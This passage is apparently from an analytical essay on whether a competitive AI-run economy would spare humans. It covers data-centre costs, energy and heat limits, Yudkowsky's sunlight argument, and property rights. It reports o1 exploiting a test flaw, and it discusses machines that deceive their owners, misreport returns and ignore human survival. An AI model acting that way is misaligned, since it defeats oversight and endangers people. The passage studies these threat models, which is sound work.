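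Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its network and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so the network costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the utility also pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for the power, customers pay 15 cents. If a data centre then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the existing wires can handle it, the network cost falls to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and everyone pays 13 cents.

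But if the new demand uses up the region's spare power stations and raises the wholesale price from 5 cents to 8, everyone pays 16 cents. The higher wholesale price outweighs the saving on wires. Both findings can be correct because they describe places with different amounts of spare capacity, and different years. Wiser and colleagues' data end in 2024, and the jump in PJM's capacity price first reached customers in June 2025.

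A fall in a state's average electricity price also doesn't necessarily mean that households pay less. Large industrial users usually pay less per unit than households, so the average can fall when a data centre opens even if no household's rate changes.

### Memory chips

The mechanism has been easier to see in the market for memory chips, because the market is worldwide and only three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all of the working memory (DRAM) in phones, laptops and servers. AI processors need a special type called high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips. Micron says this type uses about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory to store the same amount of data. So when a factory switches to high-bandwidth memory, the supply of ordinary memory falls by much more than the supply of high-bandwidth memory rises.

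In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for its Stargate data-centre project, which the companies said might need up to 900,000 silicon wafers a month. Analysts put that at around 40 per cent of world DRAM production. The letters weren't firm orders, but other buyers hurried to secure supplies. Reuters reported that Samsung's price for one common 32-gigabyte memory module rose from $149 in September to $239 in November. In December Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could serve larger, faster-growing customers.

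Memory prices rose faster in 2026. In February, the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would nearly double in the first quarter. The same month IDC, another research firm, forecast that phone makers would ship about 13 per cent fewer phones in 2026 than in 2025, the largest fall on record, and that the average phone would cost 14 per cent more. IDC expected phones under $100 to become uneconomic to make.

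A price rise like this hurts poorer buyers most. Suppose a $120 phone contains $20 of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $60. If memory triples in price and the makers pass on the cost, the price of the cheaper phone rises by a third and that of the more expensive one by 12 per cent. Some people on low incomes will keep an old phone for longer or go without, even though no AI company intended this.

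Still, memory makers can build more factories, although each takes two years or more. The industry has a history of building too many. DRAM prices collapsed in 2022 and early 2023, and the makers cut production, which is one reason they had so little to spare when AI demand rose sharply.

### Water and land

Data centres evaporate water to cool their computers, and a large one can take much of a small town's supply. In The Dalles, a town of about 16,000 people in Oregon, Google's data centres used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of all the water the town supplied. The city released the figure only after going to court to keep it from a newspaper. Information has also been hard to get in Texas. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the state's Public Utility Commission asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use in 2026,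 and only 28 replied.

National and global totals are much less alarming. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, which American public water systems supply in about half a day. The power stations that serve the data centres used another 211 billion gallons. The International Energy Agency puts data centres' water consumption worldwide at about 560 billion litres a year, including power stations. That is around 0.014 per cent of the roughly 4,000 trillion litres that people withdraw each year from rivers, lakes and aquifers, mostly for farming.

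In Loudoun County, Virginia, developers have paid more than $2 million an acre for data-centre sites, while the average acre of US farmland was worth about $4,350 in 2025. A farmer whose land developers want for a data centre therefore gives up a large sum by continuing to farm. Duvenaud worries about this opportunity cost, which already exists in a few counties.

But the total area is tiny. If the world's data centres had 100 gigawatts of capacity and needed 1,000 acres per gigawatt, they would cover about 400 square kilometres, or 0.003 per cent of the area that the world uses for crops. Running all of them on solar power at their 2024 level of use would take perhaps 5,000 square kilometres more. American farmers use over 20 times as much land to grow maize for ethanol, most of which is used as vehicle fuel.

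### How governments have responded

The cap on PJM's capacity price was a political decision. Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, filed a complaint with federal regulators in December 2024 and soon reached an agreement with PJM. In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

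In *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026), his company, Monitoring Analytics, instead proposes taking new data centres out of the ordinary auction. Their owners would have to sign 15-year contracts with new power stations, either directly or through a separate auction. If a project failed, its owners and the power station would bear the loss instead of other customers. In the 100-megawatt example, the data centre would pay $300 for its own 5 megawatts, and everyone else would keep paying $30.

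PJM has not adopted this plan. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission accepted PJM's own backstop purchase in September but suspended it until 28 February 2027. Consumer advocates from five states then asked the commission to postpone PJM's next ordinary auction, due to run from 9 to 15 December 2026, until PJM removed data centres from the forecast. PJM's board had already refused to remove them, arguing that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable and that the cap would keep costs from rising above current levels. Phillips reports in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* that the monitor warned the auction could add another $5 billion to $10 billion in costs.

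Texas acted more abruptly when, on 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's regulators to stop approving new grid connections for data centres until they had audited the projects. He demanded details of each project's finances, owners, power and water use, and plans to limit noise and traffic. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, while the highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid was 91 gigawatts. Nobody expects developers to build all of that, since many apply in several places and build in one. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) adds that the grid operator, ERCOT, postponed "Batch Zero", the study that would have determined how much power the first group of projects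 could have.

The order was narrower than it first sounded. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reports that on 14 August regulators settled on an audit of up to 300 of the more than 1,800 projects waiting to connect. ERCOT had already planned to audit some of them, and the order changed the timetable and added requirements. It did not affect data centres already running. Companies that generate all their own power on site may also be exempt, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). They would no longer compete with households for space on the grid, but they would still compete for gas and turbines.

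A 2025 Texas law requires large new users to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. When power runs short, the operator can therefore cut off data centres before homes, whatever the data centres' owners are willing to pay.

Governments are also trying to connect data centres faster. In June federal regulators told grid operators that their rules for large new users looked inadequate. PJM replied in November with a plan to study data centres and new power stations together, which it says should be twice as fast as the present process, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

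### Who is behind the bidding

Premise 4 is right that bidding can hurt people who have no part in the deal. Data centres raised the price of electricity capacity for people who used no more power than before, and AI companies' orders raised the price of memory for people buying phones. The harm was greatest where supply couldn't grow quickly, but it was far from threatening anyone's life. The average US household price of electricity was on course to rise about 5 per cent, from 17.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025 to 18.2 cents in 2026. If that price kept rising by 5 per cent a year and incomes rose by 4 per cent, a household that spends 5 per cent of its income on electricity could use the same amount for about 300 years before the bill took all of its income.

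A more important reason for caution about these cases is that nearly all the money behind the bidding comes from people, or from investors who expect people to pay later. AI companies buy memory because they expect to sell AI services. If customers stopped paying, the companies would cancel orders and phone makers could buy the chips again. By contrast, the firms in Critch's production web sell mainly to each other, so they could keep bidding after people had run out of money.

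The higher prices also benefit people who own land or shares in the companies that sell to data centres. A landowner in Loudoun County can sell a farm to a data centre for millions of dollars, and Samsung's profits go to its shareholders, including pension funds. These gains don't help a tenant in New Jersey with a higher electricity bill, but a government can tax them and give her some of the money.

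She can also vote. Abbott ordered his pause three months before an election for governor, and his opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said he had acted too late. Electricity prices became a political issue across PJM's region, and governors there formed a group to press PJM for changes. An AI-run economy could put people in danger only if political pressure like this stopped working or worked too slowly.

Slow responses to electricity shortages are already a problem. PJM's first very expensive auction took place in July 2024, and the backstop purchase meant to fill the supply gap can't take effect before the end of February 2027. Data centres are growing slowly enough for customers to tolerate that delay, but a machine economy that doubled every year would grow about sixfold in the same time.

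## What human survival requires and what sparing it would cost

When prices rise, a household can cut back on electricity but not much on food, and nobody can survive unlimited heat. The first half of premise 5 is that the low cost of keeping people alive doesn't reliably protect them. Whether this is true depends on what people physically need, how much energy there is, and how soon a growing economy would reach the limits.

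### The survival bundle in physical units

A person's food supplies about 2,000 kilocalories a day, an average power of roughly 100 watts, or 0.8 terawatts (trillion watts) for 8 billion people. Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a decent life for everyone, including housing, heating, health care, schooling and transport, would take about 480 watts per person if countries used the most efficient technology and shared it fairly evenly. The other figures in the table are rough.

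| Need | One person | 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy | 100 watts | 0.8 terawatts |
| Energy for a decent life | 480 watts | 3.8 terawatts |
| Drinking water | 3 litres a day | 9 trillion litres a year |
| Oxygen | 0.8 kilograms a day | 2.3 billion tonnes a year |
| Cropland at today's yields | 0.2 hectares | 16 million square kilometres |

About 3,000 terawatts of sunlight fall on the world's cropland, nearly 4,000 times the energy in the food people eat. The gap is so large partly because plants capture very little of the light and farmers also grow animal feed and fuel. Dorian Leger and colleagues calculated in 2021 that microbes grown in factories and fed with the help of solar electricity could produce over ten times as much protein per hectare as any staple crop.

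Of the things humans need to survive, oxygen is probably the least likely to run out, although it does in Critch's story. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it, and industry uses it up mainly by burning fuel. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) lists the world's known resources of coal, oil and gas. Burning all of them would use up only about 4 per cent of the oxygen. People could still breathe, but the carbon dioxide would have ruined the climate long before all that fuel was burned.

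### Thirteen doublings

The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, or 174,000 terawatts. This share is the area of a disc with the Earth's radius, 6,370 kilometres, divided by the area of a sphere whose radius is the Earth's distance from the Sun, 150 million kilometres. People use about 20 terawatts of energy from all commercial sources, so the sunlight reaching Earth is about 8,700 times as much. After 13 doublings, energy use would be 8,192 times what it is now, nearly as much as the sunlight reaching Earth.

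How long 13 doublings take depends on the growth rate. If energy use grows continuously at rate r, the time is ln(8,700)/r, or about 9.1/r. At 1 per cent a year that is 910 years, and at 15 per cent it is 61. Nachtrieb and Smith chose 15 per cent because data centres' electricity use has grown at about that rate over the last five years. But they apply the rate to the world's whole energy use. If only the data centres grew that fast, starting from their 2024 level, they would need about 100 years to use as much energy as all the sunlight reaching Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that higher electricity prices or more efficient computers could slow the growth. (Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit if industry moved into space.)

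In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Tom Murphy (2022) made a similar calculation that doesn't involve AI. Energy use has grown by 2 to 3 per cent a year over the past century. If it grew by about 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold every century, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching Earth in just over 400 years. Murphy uses this to illustrate how absurd it is to extrapolate growth, not as a forecast. He points out that the growth of energy use has been slowing for 50 years.

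### Waste heat

The planet would become too hot for people before energy use reached that level. Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat. Energy from coal, uranium or nuclear fusion adds to the heat the Earth receives from the Sun, even if the power stations release no carbon dioxide.

The effect of waste heat is small so far. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, divide today's energy use by the Earth's surface area of 510 trillion square metres and get 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre. But six more doublings would bring energy use to about 1,200 terawatts, which would add about 2.4 watts per square metre if it came from non-solar sources.

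Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming by balancing the heat that the planet receives against the heat that it radiates, which rises with the fourth power of its temperature:

ΔT = T × [(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

T is the present average temperature (288 kelvin, or 15 °C), Q is the waste heat per square metre, A is the share of sunlight the planet reflects (about 0.3), and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre). The table applies the formula to an economy that gets no energy from the Sun.

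| Doublings from today | Power (terawatts) | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming (°C) | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,280 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 180 | 14 |
| 9 | 10,240 | 20 | 6 | 270 | 21 |
| 10 | 20,480 | 40 | 11 | 300 | 23 |
| 13 | 163,840 | 321 | 69 | 390 | 30 |

Balbi and Lingam cite models in which about 6 °C of rapid warming causes biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and research suggesting that 12 °C would make large parts of the Earth too hot for people and most other mammals. Any warming from greenhouse gases would be additional.

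The formula probably underestimates warming, because it holds the atmosphere and the clouds fixed. When Balbi and Lingam tested it with 1.2 watts per square metre, it gave 0.36 °C, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The error grows as the planet warms, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Past a certain point the planet can no longer shed heat as fast as it gains it, and the oceans evaporate. In climate models, this point comes when the planet receives 10 to 21 per cent more sunlight than today, according to *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025). Industry would add the same amount of heat by releasing 24 to 50 watts per square metre, which the economy would reach soon after its ninth or tenth doubling.

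These limits are serious, but nobody knows when or whether people would reach them. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) sets the highest acceptable warming at 7 °C above pre-industrial levels and finds that an economy growing by 2 per cent a year would reach it within a few centuries at best. Abbot and Malani are more optimistic. They split the growth in energy use of about 2.07 per cent a year since 1965 into population growth of 1.54 per cent and growth in income per person of 1.73 per cent, minus an efficiency gain of 1.2 per cent. If population stopped growing, energy use would grow by only 0.53 per cent a year, and the heat limit would be 1,500 to 2,000 years away.

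That reason for optimism is weaker for an AI-run economy. The human population may level off because people are choosing to have fewer children, but owners can keep building machines as long as it is profitable. There would also be less reason to stop before the heat killed people, since many computer chips can run at 80 °C, although cooling them costs more in a hot climate. Heat output may have to double several times to go from a level that would kill people to one that would make industry unprofitable.

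### Solar power and industry in space

Solar power adds less heat because most of the sunlight a panel absorbs would have warmed the Earth anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the ground or the clouds would otherwise reflect into space. According to Balbi and Lingam, perfectly black panels that turned all the light into useful power would add 0.3 units of heat per unit of power. At that rate, 1,200 terawatts would add about 0.7 watts per square metre instead of 2.4.

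Real panels add more, depending on where they stand. Suppose a panel reflects 10 per cent of the light and turns 20 per cent into electricity. On farmland that used to reflect 20 per cent, it absorbs an extra 10 units of heat for every 20 units of electricity. On a bright desert that used to reflect 40 per cent, it absorbs an extra 30, so the panel warms the planet more than a fusion plant with the same output of electricity. (The fusion plant's own waste heat would narrow the gap or reverse it.)

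The bigger problem for people is that panels take up land. Murphy calculated in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), on his blog Do the Math, that covering all the land on Earth with panels of 20 per cent efficiency would yield about 7,000 terawatts. Generating 1,200 terawatts would take up a sixth of all land, or roughly 25 million square kilometres, which is more than the world now uses for crops. The main threat to people would therefore be heat if the economy grew on fusion, and loss of farmland if it grew on solar power. Panels at sea would avoid both problems for a time, since they would take up no land and open water already absorbs most of the sunlight that reaches it.

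Moving industry into space would avoid both for much longer. Abbot and Malani point out that people could stay on Earth while the factories moved. But the energy has to be used in space, too. If satellites beamed solar power down to computers on the ground, the computers would heat the planet as much as if they ran on fusion. Computers in orbit would radiate their heat into space. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres.

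The Sun's total output is about 2.2 billion times what reaches the Earth, so an economy already using as much energy as the Earth receives could double its use another 31 times by spreading through the solar system. At 30 per cent growth a year, this would take about 72 years. By then its collectors would surround the Sun, and their owners would have to leave a gap for any sunlight to reach the Earth.

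### Whether sparing people is too cheap to refuse

Some supporters of effective accelerationism say that superintelligent machines would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The numbers seem to support them, since the machines would give up 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied in an essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He compares the machines to Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77 of that fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give someone $77, but he doesn't send it to everyone who would like it, because he would need a reason. Trade wouldn't reliably provide one, since he won't pay $77 for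 a biscuit that he can buy more cheaply elsewhere.

Yudkowsky also explains why he expects machines to want all the sunlight. If a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies also train AI to persist with hard problems. During a security test in 2024, OpenAI's model o1 found that the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. It used a flaw in the test system to start the program and make it print the secret answer. Yudkowsky adds that even an AI that wanted little might build a more ambitious one to do its work, and that an AI with a hundred goals would still want all the sunlight if more energy could always advance just one of them.

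The o1 example is evidence of persistence, but it is weaker evidence that an AI would keep collecting energy forever, because o1's task had a definite end. Yudkowsky's point about companies is stronger because it concerns which systems people choose to build and doesn't require every AI to be ambitious.

The essay's main conclusion is narrow, as Yudkowsky says himself. He argues that the size of the solar system would not protect people from machines that cared nothing for them. He believes that the machines would not care, but he leaves that argument for elsewhere. If they did care, he says, even a small solar system would do, since 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's body running. (That is the energy in the food, without the sunlight needed to grow it.)

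Most of the replies are therefore about whether the machines would care a little about people. In *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, an online discussion of the essay, one reader points to arguments by Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman that a superintelligence might give slight weight to existing people's wishes. If sparing them would take half a billionth of its resources, a slight weight could be enough. Another reader imagines that you founded a company that earned $77 a year, and Arnault seized it and built it into a business earning $170 billion. You then ask him to keep paying you $77 a year so that you don't starve. Many people who would ignore a stranger's request for money would grant this one.

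Others in the discussion doubt that humans would be the only ones with a claim on a superintelligence. Thousands of earlier AI systems might have similar claims, and these could add up, just as giving $77 to everyone alive would cost Arnault about $600 billion. Humans did build the first AI, but it is unclear whether this would matter to a machine, and it depends on how people train it.

An AI that cares a little about people might still care too little to keep them alive, or care in the wrong way. It might be willing to pay a dollar to keep someone alive, but if other machines were taking the Earth apart, air and food would cost more than that. It might also care about people in a distorted way and keep them in conditions they would hate. One reader argues that if an AI could have a faint wish to protect weak creatures, it could equally have a faint wish to watch its enemies suffer, which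 might be worse for people than death.

An AI might also spare people for two reasons that don't depend on kindness. First, killing them might take a lot of resources because they would fight back, though this would stop mattering if the AI had weapons that worked before anyone noticed. Second, it might want to impress other AIs, including any it expected to meet later in space. An AI that destroyed its makers to gain half a billionth of its income would look like a bad partner. The second reason applies best to an AI that expects to meet equals and thinks they will judge it by how it treats the weak.

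The argument that sparing people would take few resources has a more general weakness. Its figure of 4.5 parts in 10 billion applies only after industry has spread around the Sun, and growth starts on Earth, where the factories are. An economy that was covering the land with solar panels would give up about 11 per cent of the land if it left today's cropland alone. It could instead house people in compact cities and make their food from electricity. If food factories were 15 per cent efficient, people would need about 9 terawatts, including the energy for a decent life, or 0.13 per cent of the 7,000 terawatts available. Sparing people could therefore take anything from a tenth of an economy's resources to almost nothing, depending on how they live and how far industry has spread.

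Machines that gain from starting quickly might also value early energy more than its share suggests. One reader notes that a faster start would let an AI send out more spacecraft sooner and reach more stars before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

### Sparing people when nobody decides

Yudkowsky and most of his critics imagine a decision-maker like Arnault, who chooses whether to give up some of his wealth. If premise 3 is right, there may be no such decision-maker, only competitors that grow at different speeds. A competitor that spared people would then have to survive against the others while giving up the resources that people need.

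Suppose two machine economies start out the same size and grow by 30 per cent a year, and one of them spends 0.1 per cent of its growth on keeping people alive. It grows by 29.97 per cent instead. After t years its size relative to its rival's is

e^(−0.0003t)

This falls to one half after about 2,300 years (ln(2)/0.0003). If growth compounds annually instead of continuously, it takes about 3,000 years. The result depends strongly on the share.

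| Share of growth spent on people | Years until relative size halves |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 10% | 23 |
| 50% | 5 |

Growth at 30 per cent a year couldn't last for 2,300 years. An economy that started with today's energy use would need the Sun's whole output after about 102 years. By then, a competitor that devoted 0.1 per cent of its growth to people would be only 3 per cent smaller than a rival that devoted none. If it devoted 10 per cent, it would be less than a twentieth of the rival's size.

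The handicap could be even smaller, because the number of people need not grow with the economy. Suppose an economy with 100 terawatts sets aside a fixed 5 terawatts for people and reinvests the rest, while its rival reinvests all 100. The reinvested parts grow at the same rate, so the first economy ends up 5 per cent smaller than its rival, and that percentage never increases. Over a long period of growth, natural selection would hardly act against sparing people, provided they accepted a fixed amount of power. This is the best reason to doubt that competition alone would kill them.

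The calculation fails when growth reaches a hard resource limit. While there is still unused land, a slightly slower competitor keeps growing. Once all the land is in use, one competitor can grow only if another shrinks, and a small handicap decides which one shrinks. If the sparing type leaves 0.1 per cent fewer copies in each generation, the ratio of its numbers to its rival's halves after 693 generations. That would take about 17,000 years for human families, but less than six months for factories that copied themselves every six hours, as in Critch's fastest story.

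Conquest could make small differences matter even sooner. In a model of battle that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of enemies. A force of 100 beats an equally skilled force of 97 and has about 24 fighters left, because a force's strength in the model is proportional to the square of its size, and 100² − 97² is roughly 24². The economy that was 3 per cent smaller after a century of sparing people could in theory lose everything. Real wars also depend on luck, surprise and terrain, and an advantage for defenders would protect the smaller side.

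The calculation also leaves out damage to the habitat. A single competitor can feed people from its own resources, but it can't keep the planet cool by limiting only its own heat. Suppose people can live comfortably only if ten equal competitors keep their total waste heat below 1,200 terawatts. If one limits itself to its share of 120 while the other nine release 1,000 each, it gives up most of its power and the planet still overheats. Limiting the total requires a rule that binds all ten, which premise 3 rules out. People's small resource needs therefore protect them much better against hunger than against heat.

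### How wild species have fared

Humans' treatment of other species is a test of the argument that AI would spare humans because doing so would take few resources. Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues estimated in 2013 that humans take or prevent about 25 per cent of the plant growth that the land could produce, leaving about three-quarters for other species. The human share had risen from 13 per cent in 1910, while the population grew fourfold and economic output 17-fold. An economy can therefore grow much faster than its use of plant growth.

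Wild mammals have done far worse than this figure suggests. According to Bar-On and colleagues, the total mass of wild land mammals has fallen to about a seventh of what it was before humans spread around the world. In 2023, Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated the remaining mass at about 22 million tonnes, or less than 3 kilograms for each person alive, compared with 390 million tonnes for people.

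People took much more from animals than their share of plants. They also hunted them, divided up their territory and took the best land, so the share of energy that the stronger party leaves behind is a poor guide to how many of the weaker party survive. Much of the decline in animals also came long before industry, when a few million people with spears had far less power than a modern economy has.

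Yet fewer than 2 per cent of known mammal species have died out since 1500, though many more are in danger. If the human population fell to a seventh of its current size, more than a billion people would still be alive. The comparison with wild mammals therefore supports a forecast of mass death better than one of extinction.

It also shows how a society that cares a little behaves. Governments have designated about a sixth of the world's land as protected. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggests that the Earth might become something like a national park, since its share of the planets' total mass is about as small as the parks' share of land. Another reader objects that people put parks where the land is worth little.

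Andrew Deutz and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world was spending $124 billion to $143 billion a year on protecting nature and needed to spend $722 billion to $967 billion. Closing the gap would have taken less than 1 per cent of world output. People could afford this and many wanted it, but they still have not paid for it.

### The rising value of an acre

As technology makes each square kilometre more productive, the opportunity cost of the land people live on rises. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud gave the example of a family's acre that could be used to run millions of virtual minds instead.

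His figure is possible but hard to reach. An acre receives about 750 kilowatts of sunlight on average, which good panels could turn into about 150 kilowatts of electricity. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so the acre could power about 7,500 virtual minds that used as much. To fit a million, engineers would have to run each on 0.15 watts, less than a hundredth of what a brain uses. Each time they halved the power needed for a mind, the family would displace twice as many minds on the same land.

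Murphy gives an economic reason why necessities can't keep getting cheaper relative to everything else. Suppose physical goods such as food and energy make up half the economy and then stop growing, while other activities keep the whole economy growing tenfold a century. Physical goods would be 5 per cent of the economy after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 200. One rich person could then buy up all the food and raise the price. Murphy concludes that prices would stop falling long before this. In an AI-run economy, a machine-run company could instead buy up the fields for solar panels.

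The money forgone by sparing something can therefore stay a tiny share of the economy and still become hard to refuse. If Arnault's fortune grew a thousandfold, the share of it that Yudkowsky compares to the Earth's sunlight would be worth $77,000 instead of $77. The opportunity cost of a family's acre could rise in the same way.

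## Whether ownership and political power can protect people who no longer produce

People who own the land they live on can refuse to give it up to the machines, but only as long as courts and police uphold their title. The second half of premise 5 is that such ownership does not reliably protect people.

### The case for relying on ownership

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers a world with many competing AI systems. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, and that governments regulate little but protect property well. Wages may then fall below subsistence, as in Barnett's argument, and capital earns all the income. People who own some capital become very rich, and the rest depend on charity or redistribution.

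Even a tiny share of a much larger economy could be ample. The world now produces about $110 trillion of goods and services a year. If output grew a thousandfold and people kept only 1 per cent of it, they would each have nearly $140,000 a year.

A constant share of the economy would protect its owner even if the price of food rose a thousandfold along with her income. Suppose landowners receive a tenth of all income, as in Barnett's example, and people own everything in equal shares. Even if all the rent came from cropland, each person could rent an equal part of it, about 0.2 hectares, for a tenth of her income. Her income would rise as fast as the rent, so she could feed herself however much the economy grew. She would be unable to afford that much land only if her share fell below a tenth of the average.

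Paul Christiano put the optimistic case to Critch in 2021, in the discussion under the production web essay. He agreed that companies loyal to their shareholders would automate, trade with each other and reinvest nearly everything. But he asked at what point such a company would use its resources against its shareholders. He argued that if food and oxygen were running out, an AI that served the shareholders would work as hard to secure both as it had to build factories. An automated chief executive could also explain to the board what was about to happen.

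Critch answered that the boards would have given up those meetings. Each board finds that checking the machine's decisions slows its company down, so it tells the machine to act without asking. The machine may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. All the boards wish the others would stop, but they can't reach an agreement, and antitrust law makes that harder.

Christiano wasn't persuaded. He said that a machine that keeps its owners content while knowingly doing things that will kill them is a central example of the misalignment that researchers are trying to prevent. He also thought that the share of wealth held by owners with human needs would shrink very slowly. In his example, the average owner saves 99 per cent of income and one owner saves only 95 per cent. He estimated that this second owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half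 while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If both earn the same return, her share falls by only about a third, because her wealth grows about 6,900-fold (10,000 to the power of 95/99).

Christiano has the stronger argument about food. Competition explains why the companies produce so much, but not why their owners would stop receiving any of it. His case is weaker for rivers and air. Another reader pointed out that companies try to raise their share price, which is different from benefiting their shareholders. For example, a company can raise its share price by polluting a river that its shareholders drink from.

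### How a share can shrink

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that the French economist Thomas Piketty's prediction of ever more concentrated wealth, though wrong about the past, would be right about a fully automated future. Until now, a growing stock of machines has made workers relatively scarcer and raised their pay, which spread the gains. Once machines can do the work, wages no longer spread the gains, and those who own and save the most grow richer than everyone else. Trammell and Patel conclude that a worldwide and steeply progressive tax on capital would be more or less the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

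Some critics disputed the essay's premises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to its assumption that human property rights would survive among machines able to run everything. Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, expected people to keep paying for things because other people had made them.

Wealth is already unequal enough to matter for survival. The poorer half of the world's adults own about 2 per cent of its wealth, so on average each has about 4 per cent of an equal share. In the cropland example each would need 10 per cent of an equal share, so most of them could not live on their property if their wages disappeared. Much of what they own is housing, land and livestock, and very little is shares in AI companies.

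Owners can lose their share of the economy by living on their capital. Christiano's owner loses hers slowly because she spends only 5 per cent of her income, but a poorer owner has to spend a larger fraction. Suppose all the other owners reinvest everything, so that the economy and the price of the survival bundle both grow by 10 per cent a year. One owner earns the same 10 per cent on her capital, and staying alive costs her 4 per cent of that capital in the first year. Because her costs rise as fast as the economy, she loses another 4 per cent of her original share every year and has nothing left after 25 years. If the price of the bundle stayed flat, she could live on her capital for ever and would never lose more than 40 per cent of her original share. Capital therefore protects its owner well while land and energy are plentiful, but scarcity makes it much less effective.

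Another danger is that newcomers dilute people's share of resources. Bostrom's chapter describes a society that gives every new person or digital mind resources from a common pool. Through selection, the population then tends to grow until resources limit it. Suppose 8 billion people share a fund equally with 8 million digital minds, whose number doubles every month. People would receive about half of the fund after 10 months and about 0.1 per cent after 20 months. Parents, human or digital, could prevent this by providing for their offspring from their own wealth.

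Governments can also take property, sometimes while paying for it. After the Second World War, Japan's government compelled absentee landlords to sell it their fields, then resold them to the tenants. It set the prices before a period of severe inflation, so many landlords received almost nothing in real terms. The reform was popular because the tenants were the ones doing the farming. In an AI-run economy, all human owners would be in the landlords' position. Even a small yearly risk of confiscation becomes large over time. An owner with a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything has only a 37 per cent chance of keeping it for a century.

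An owner who doesn't understand her company has to rely on its reports. In Critch's story, board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Suppose the machines that run a company divert 1 per cent of its value each year to projects of their own, and report slightly lower returns. After 70 years the owner has about half of what she should have, although no single year's accounts looked wrong. An honest AI auditor might catch this, so owners would be much safer with even one capable system they could trust.

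If the law let AI systems own property, their wealth could outgrow that of human owners without their stealing anything. A human owner spends some of her wealth on food and enjoyment, and often divides the rest among several heirs. An AI system needs only electricity and repairs, and could reinvest everything else for centuries. Such systems would be the patient savers in the 25-year example.

### The aristocracy and the monarchy

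Duvenaud uses two historical examples to show that owners can lose their position without anyone planning it. He told Wiblin that before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned all the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs. Yet they mostly didn't share in the new wealth, and as far as he understands, they ended up a little poorer in absolute terms. Kings began by owning everything and became figureheads with a small income.

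The history of the aristocracy is less clear-cut, because many landowners shared in industrial growth by owning the coal under their fields or the ground on which cities were spreading. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines towards Manchester, and the Dukes of Westminster are still among the richest people in Britain because their ancestors owned farmland that is now central London. Landowners made up roughly half of Britain's richest people until about 1880, more than a century after industrialisation began.

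The landowners' decline came later, and mostly for other reasons. Railways and steamships brought cheap grain from North America, and the price of wheat in Britain fell by more than half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s. Farm rents fell too because land had become less scarce, the opposite of what Duvenaud fears for people in an AI-run economy. Taxes on inherited estates did further damage, as the top rate rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 40 per cent in 1919. Parliament raised them after it had given most working men the vote and, in 1911, removed the House of Lords' power to block such laws.

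The aristocracy lost political control before it lost most of its land, which supports part of Duvenaud's argument. Wealth did not keep it in power indefinitely, and without power it couldn't prevent heavy taxes. But this decline took generations, and families that sold their estates usually remained comfortable by ordinary standards.

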